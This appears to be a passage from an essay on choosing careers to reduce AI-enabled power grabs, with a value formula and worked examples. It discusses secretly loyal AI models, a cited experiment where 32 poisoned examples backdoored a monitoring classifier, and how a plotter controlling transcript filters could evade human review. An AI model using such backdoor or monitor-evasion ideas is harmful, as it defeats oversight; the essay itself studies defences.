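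Others want to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes a campaign to prohibit it. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt says he wants Britain to lead a pause. The coalition he supports would lift the prohibition only after scientists agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly backed it.

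An effective moratorium would have a wider reach than any other measure in this field, because it would deny the most capable systems to company heads, presidents and foreign states. It would also give slower institutions time to prepare. But a system that perfectly obeys one person might count as safe and controllable, so protection against power grabs would depend mostly on the condition about public support. A ban on superintelligence might also start too late, since less capable systems could already replace enough soldiers and officials to make a coup easier.

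Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building it. According to Marketing AI Institute, he argues that the ban would therefore require an approved institution to build it, under governments that already have armies and police. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His objection is strong against any ban that includes an official project. Governments could instead prohibit large training runs and build nothing themselves, but their inspectors would still need considerable powers.

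Someone drawn to this campaign can compare it with other work as they would any other option. The benefit would be enormous if the campaign succeeded, but one more campaigner probably raises the chance of success very little.

### A procedure for one person

People can choose more easily if they start with one power-seeker, then consider how likely that actor is to attempt a power grab and whether their own skills could affect the attempt. For instance, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at frontier AI companies by the time those companies automate research. This prediction matters most to people with experience in security or counter-intelligence.

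The next step is to find the weakest link in the defences against that power-seeker. In the *a*, *b*, *c* model described earlier, this might be safeguards that fail, safeguards that somebody can remove, or institutions that can't stop the attempt. The person then estimates how much a year of competent work would strengthen that link, and makes three adjustments:

value of a year = *g* × *f* × *u* × *p*

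- *g* is the gain from a year of work by a typical competent person, measured here in hundredths of a percentage point on the chance of stopping the attempt.
- *f* is fit. It is 1 for a typical competent person, 2 for someone who would do twice as much, and 0.5 for someone who would do half.
- *u* is the chance that nobody equally good would otherwise do the work.
- *p* is the chance that the post exists and the person gets it. For someone already employed, it is the chance that the employer allows the work.

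Someone comparing two jobs that address the same power-seeker doesn't need to estimate how likely an attempted power grab is, because that likelihood multiplies the value of both jobs equally. They do need the estimate if the jobs address different power-seekers. They also have to account for what they would have achieved in their next-best job, which may be far from zero.

The table uses a low and a high value for each input because a single guess would look more precise than it is. Multiplying the low values together gives the bottom of the range, and multiplying the high values gives the top. This exaggerates the uncertainty, since all four inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme together. The middle value is the square root of the product of these two results, which suits quantities that multiply. Every number is invented to show the method.

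| Person and option | *g* | *f* | *u* | *p* | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer: extend controls to executives | 20–100 | 1–1.5 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.3–0.8 | 2.4–96 | 15 |
| Security engineer: join an outside evaluator | 30–150 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.75–54 | 6.4 |
| Legislative lawyer: draft rules for government AI | 20–200 | 1–1.5 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.4–0.9 | 2.4–189 | 21 |
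| Legislative lawyer: join a law-following AI team | 10–100 | 0.5–1.2 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.2–48 | 3.1 |
| Graduate: fellowship on secret loyalties | 10–50 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.02–0.15 | 0.02–5.4 | 0.33 |
| Graduate: job in a government audit office | 2–20 | 0.5–1 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.03–8 | 0.49 |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so the middle values can only suggest where to start.

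### A security engineer at a frontier AI company

The engineer worries most about the chief executive of her own company. The weakest point in the company's safeguards is that the chief executive can probably see, change or switch off the controls that everyone else has to follow. The engineer could stay and extend those controls to executives, for example by sending copies of the logs to an outside body, or she could join the outside body and check several companies.

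Staying scores higher because she knows the systems and already has a job. The estimate depends heavily on *p*, the chance that managers let her do this work, which has a middle value of about 49%. If she thinks it is below roughly 20%, joining the outside evaluator becomes the better option. A firm offer from the evaluator would also make that the better option, since it raises that option's *p* from a middle value of 20% to 100% and its result from 6.4 to about 32. She can learn a lot about both chances by asking her manager about the project and applying for the other job.

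*Expert Survey* (2025) gives her little help with *g*. It asked specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability. Access control scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, while defending against poisoned data and backdoors scored 3.75 for both. Multiplying the scores gives 13.1 and 14.1, a difference too small to matter when only four people rated each area. The survey also covered security in general, and an access rule that stops a thief may not stop an executive who can cancel the rule.

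Forethought's agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples planted a backdoor in a classifier, a model that screens what other models do. The classifier still passed adversarial testing. An engineer who wants to catch an executive's secret training run therefore shouldn't rely on a monitor trained by that executive's team, and might do more good by getting the company to use a monitor from another supplier than by improving its own.

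If she worried mainly about foreign thieves, she would probably get permission more easily, because her company also wants to keep thieves out. But colleagues would be more likely to do the work without her, which lowers *u*.

### A lawyer on a legislature's staff

The lawyer worries about an elected president who wants obedient AI systems in the police and army. No law prevents the president from buying them, and legislators can't read the records of what the systems do. The lawyer could draft a bill that requires searchable records and gives the legislature's audit office access to them. Or the lawyer could join a technical team and write cases for training AI agents to refuse unlawful orders.

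The estimate of *g* for the bill assumes that a good law would raise the chance of stopping the attempt by 4 to 10 percentage points, and that a year of the lawyer's work would raise the chance of passing such a law by 5 to 20 points. Multiplying the low values gives 0.2 points and multiplying the high values gives 2 points, which are 20 and 200 in the table's units.

On these numbers, working on the bill is much better than the technical job, with a middle estimate almost seven times as high. But that estimate assumes the lawyer's work raises the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. If the true figure is below about 1.5 points, perhaps because the president's allies control the relevant committee and will block any version, joining the technical team is better. The lawyer should therefore talk to staff in both parties before spending a year on the draft.

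The answer would also change if several other offices were already drafting the same clause. The middle value of *u* for the bill is about 46%, and it would have to fall below about 7% to reverse the answer if nothing else changed. That could happen after a scandal, when many offices want a bill. The lawyer could then stay in the same job and move to a neglected question, such as which robots an army may use inside its own country.

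### A graduate with no specialism

The graduate is choosing between a fellowship on secret loyalties, which mainly addresses power grabs by company heads, and a junior job in a government audit office, which mainly addresses power grabs by presidents. The table assumes that company heads and presidents are equally likely to attempt one. On that assumption, the audit job is only about 1.5 times as valuable, so a graduate who thinks company heads are more than 1.5 times as likely as presidents to try should prefer the fellowship.

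Getting the fellowship is the main difficulty. MATS, an AI safety research programme, has a group on secret loyalties that looks for people with experience of machine-learning research, coding agents and threat modelling. Published papers and academic research posts also help, although a master's degree doesn't count as a research post. A history graduate would probably not get in, so *p* is only 2% to 15%. An offer would be strong evidence that this estimate was too low, and would raise the fellowship's middle result from 0.33 to about 6.

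Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026, was open to a wider range of people. Forethought sought expertise in areas such as national security, auditing and democratic backsliding, but encouraged people to write even if they lacked the right background or a concrete plan. It offered funding, introductions and advice, and warned that some applicants would get no reply. Responding to a call like this is worth an afternoon of a graduate's time, even if the chance of success is low.

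The table also leaves out what the graduate would learn. Suppose two years in the audit office raised their fit for specialist work from 0.4 to 1.2 and their chance of getting such a post from about 5% to 30%. One later year would then be worth about 5.4 in the table's units, or 16 times as much as an untrained year in the fellowship row. Even with only a 10% chance that work in that later year still mattered, its expected value would be about 0.54, more than the untrained year's 0.33. Training is therefore a reasonable choice even for someone who expects fast progress, unless they are nearly certain that the important decisions will be over by then.

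### What has to be ready before powerful systems arrive

Some safeguards are much easier to install while people still do the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how companies are passing research, review and decisions to AI agents. By November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect AI agents to run the whole process in 2027 or 2028.

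Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned AI, but the trend also helps a human plotter. If reviewers picked 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts at random, a plotter with four flagged sessions would have about a 1 in 500 chance that a person read any of them. In practice, AI systems filter the flags first, which would probably raise that chance for an obvious plot, though a plotter who controlled the filter could lower it.

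The pressure to remove people will also grow. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A rule that requires two people to approve each training run will look like a bigger delay every month. Writing the rule now, while people already approve these runs, would be easier than bringing them back after the company has built its whole process around working without them.

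The most urgent measures are therefore those that work only if they are in place early. Nobody can reconstruct training records that a company never kept. A model's fingerprint helps only if somebody sent it to an outside body before the model changed. Whistleblower protection is useful only while human employees can still see what is happening. Governments should also decide whom a military system will obey before they buy it, since an army that depends on thousands of robots would struggle to replace them.

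Hadshar also argues for starting with the early problems because people can help with them only by acting now, while far more AI labour may be available for the later ones. An AI system might soon draft an excellent treaty on autonomous weapons in an hour, but it can't go back and persuade a defence ministry to keep records that the ministry has already decided not to keep. Longview Philanthropy thinks steps that are hard to reverse could plausibly happen within five years, and it asked applicants for useful results in months rather than years.

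### What may become possible only after an incident

Other measures probably won't be adopted without a public shock. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after a Senate investigation had exposed years of abuses by intelligence agencies. In July 2025, South Korea's legislature barred soldiers and police from entering the National Assembly without the speaker's permission, seven months after President Yoon had sent troops there.

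Laws that would heavily burden a powerful company or agency are the most likely to have to wait for an incident. Examples are laws that let inspectors enter an AI company unannounced, ban a whole category of domestic robots, or halt large training runs. For reform to follow, the incident must also leave the legislature able to act, which a successful coup would not.

People can still draft clauses in advance, since a bill can pass as quickly as the one in Illinois did. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an alarming but failed power grab in the next few years, and a ready draft would raise the chance of a strong law afterwards from 20% to 50%. The draft then adds 9 percentage points to the chance of getting that law. If the chance of such an incident is only 5%, it adds 1.5 points. A lawyer who could add 2 points by pushing an unpopular bill today should therefore prepare the draft if the chance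 of an incident is 30%, and push the bill if it is 5%.

It is better to start engineering measures that take years to build before an incident occurs. A legislature can require tamper checks right after a failed coup, but chips already installed without the necessary hardware can't support them. Engineers can build and test a tamper-check system earlier, even if no customer wants it yet.

### Publicity

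80,000 Hours warns that drawing attention to AI-enabled power grabs could make them more likely. The attention might give power-seekers ideas, prompt people who would benefit from concentrated power to oppose safeguards, or lead rival groups to try to seize power first. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency measures and audits, to detailed studies of how a power grab might succeed.

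Some of these ideas are not secret, since any head of state can work out that a loyal robot army would be useful. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that authors should think about what a particular reader already knows. She has no technical background and doubts she would think of a clever technical route that the head of an AI company had missed. But she might notice something that a head of state in a country with little AI had not, so she would be more careful with ideas of that kind. In general, she advises keeping public work abstract and being wary of publishing new methods.

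Abstract warnings are less useful to the engineers who have to fix the problem, so security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw and publish the details after it has released a fix. This fails if the researchers are worried about the company's chief executive. They would then need to tell a trusted outside body instead, such as a government testing institute.

Test models with secret loyalties raise the same problem, because researchers have to learn how to plant a loyalty to study it. When a reader objected that this was "very dual use", one of Forethought's collaborators on the agenda replied that researchers could record what they learned from studying the models without describing how they had planted the loyalties. That is a sensible compromise, but it makes the results harder for others to check, and a capable attacker could still learn something from the findings.

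The estimate of *g* should also include the risk that a project backfires. Suppose a project has a 95% chance of producing one unit of benefit and a 5% chance of doing ten units of harm. Its expected value is 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45 units, less than half the benefit if it goes well. If the chance of harm is 10%, the expected value is negative. This is a good reason for an inexperienced researcher to get feedback before publishing, as 80,000 Hours advises.

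Hadshar thinks this kind of caution suits some people better than others. Researchers who need to follow an argument wherever it goes and publish the result may be unhappy in a field where they have to think strategically about what they write. The graduate and the engineer should take that into account when they estimate *f*.

### Partisanship

A safeguard against the current president looks like an attack on the president's party. If one party adopts the cause, the other may block every bill associated with it, and safeguards that need support from both will fail. Longview's call excluded proposals that were partisan or aimed at influencing elections. Hadshar first wrote her 80,000 Hours profile about AI-enabled coups. She changed the subject to extreme power concentration partly because it sounded less provocative ("Boring is good", she told her interviewer) and partly because she had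 come to care more about other routes to power.

Neutral language has drawbacks too. A legislator who reads only about "power concentration" may think of monopolies and vote for a competition bill that does nothing about armies. Whatever the campaign calls the forbidden conduct, the legal text still has to describe it precisely. A lawyer could make a bill less partisan by delaying its start until after the next presidential election, since neither party would know when voting whom it will restrain. But that would leave the current president unrestrained for the rest of the term, and the AI systems might already be in service by then.

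### Integrity tools that a state could misuse

As Longview warned, a state could use tamper checks to control what developers train. For example, it could refuse to register any model that answered questions about the state's abuses, then order data centres to run only registered models.

Engineers can limit this danger when they design the system. A registry could report whether a model matches its fingerprint without having any power to stop the model from running. Several bodies could hold copies, so that one ministry couldn't delete an entry on its own. The registry could also cover only models that governments use. Leaving out private models would protect dissidents, but it would make a company's secretly loyal model harder to find.

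Tighter security at AI companies involves a similar compromise. It slows the spread of advanced AI to others, which keeps power somewhat more concentrated. 80,000 Hours still expects it to reduce the risk overall, because it also makes it harder for insiders and infiltrators to plant loyalties in the models or misuse them. That judgement depends on the security rules applying to executives, since rules that exempt the chief executive would mainly protect her advantage.
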